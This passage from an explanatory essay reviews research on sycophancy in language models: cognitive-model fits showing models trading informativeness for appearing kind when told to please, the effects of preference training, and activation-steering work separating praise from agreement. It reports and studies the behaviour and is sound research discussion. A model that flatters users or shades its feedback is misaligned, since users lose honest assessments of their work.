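The formula also allows for praise that doesn't soften a criticism. It predicts that a speaker who cares only about kindness will say "amazing" however good or bad the work is, and that one who mainly wants to appear kind will be excessively positive. That resembles the praise-only reply to the café user. Speakers become tactfully indirect when the work is poor and they also want to seem honest. So the face-giving and redress accounts could describe the same speaker with different weights on these goals.

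But people could choose only from the eight phrases that Zhao and Hawkins later reused, so they couldn't combine a compliment with a criticism. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that speakers normally have many more options, such as praising a metaphor in the second stanza.

### Fitting the formula to language models

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of the formula to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models chose among the same eight phrases for work rated from one to five stars. The researchers varied the models' instructions and how much they could reason before answering, then estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices.

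The models responded to instructions much as you'd expect from the formula, but more strongly than people did. When told to be informative, they gave more weight to informativeness. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, they shifted towards what Murthy and colleagues call a sycophantic pattern, putting a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informativeness or the listener's actual feelings.

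The effect of reasoning depended on the goal. With no stated goal, models that reasoned first projected more honesty. On a scale from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative), the mixture they projected rose by about 0.23 with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. But when models were instructed to please, the shift towards the sycophantic pattern was sharpest when a small reasoning budget was introduced. This is some evidence of reasoning from ends to means, since the models pursued a given goal harder when they could reason first. However, the researchers supplied that goal, so it didn't come from any face of the model's own.

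Without instructions to be informative or kind, most models in Zhao and Hawkins's study chose phrases much as they did when told to be both. But GPT-4o's choices were almost identical to those it made when told only to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99. Zhao and Hawkins concluded that it was difficult to say which goals models implicitly pursue.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through preference training. Training on HH-RLHF, which records human preferences, generally led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. That fits the idea that human raters prefer kinder wording because they have face themselves. But HH-RLHF also emphasises harmlessness, while UltraFeedback emphasises following instructions and telling the truth, so the content of the datasets may matter more than who supplied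 the ratings.

The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the choice of dataset. Qwen kept a higher weight on informativeness than Llama throughout, and most of the change in both models happened in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the text a model first learns from may have an outsized influence, which would support copying as an explanation. But both models had been through instruction training before the experiment, so the difference between them could have come from that stage. The Llama model was also the 8-billion-parameter version that had struggled with Zhao and Hawkins's task, which makes the weights estimated for it harder to trust.

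A formula can fit a model's choices well even if the model calculates nothing like it, just as an equation can describe the path of a thrown ball. Murthy and colleagues found that their estimated weights predicted new choices better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. The weights therefore capture something stable in the models' behaviour, but this doesn't show that a concern for appearance is needed to explain it. Appearing kind and being kind both favour positive words, so a few multiple-choice answers may not separate them well.

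### Praise and agreement inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests whether praise and agreement depend on the same internal signal. If they did, the signal that led a model to praise the café plan would also tend to make it accept the four-month estimate.

The researchers built pairs of messages and replies about simple arithmetic and facts. In one example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply either agrees or corrects them. The researchers independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained exaggerated praise, such as "You are brilliant." They recorded the network's internal activity as a long list of numbers and averaged it separately over replies with and without praise. The difference between the two averages is a direction that distinguishes praise from its absence. They used the same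 method to find directions for agreement with right claims and for agreement with wrong ones.

The direction for praise was almost unrelated to the directions for the two kinds of agreement. Its similarity to each was below 0.2 at every layer of the network, on a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Removing the signals for praise did not reduce the researchers' ability to detect agreement.

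To test whether these directions affect what a model writes, the researchers added the praise direction to the network's activity as it produced text. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in praise | Largest change in either kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.75 | 7.89 |

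Praise changed far more than agreement in all three models, although the effect on agreement in Llama was not negligible. Changing agreement likewise had much less effect on praise. Developers could therefore reduce a model's flattery without making it more willing to contradict users, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot might stop calling the café plan fantastic but still accept the four-month estimate.

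To measure praise, the researchers had each model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a separate program to classify the adjective. This narrow measure captures praise of the person but misses compliments on plans and ideas, which chat models give more often. The researchers themselves had also written the praise into the example replies, and they note that a test with naturally occurring praise would be stronger evidence.

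The experiment also does not show that models choose praise to protect face. A model could control praise and disagreement separately and still use praise whenever it was about to disagree. To separate the two behaviours, the researchers deliberately made praise equally available for right and wrong claims. That was sensible, but it removed any link between praise and correction that the model might ordinarily follow.

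Researchers could test this more directly by looking at the model's activity just before it writes the first word of a reply. That activity can carry information about later words, so it may differ depending on whether the reply will contain criticism. If it does, researchers could strengthen the signal for coming criticism while the model answers a user with a sound café plan. More opening praise would suggest that the model uses compliments to prepare users for bad news. Researchers could also weaken the praise direction while the model criticises the flawed plan, to see what replaces the missing compliment. Even a clear result would show only that the model responds to a threat to the user's face, not whether it has any face of its own.
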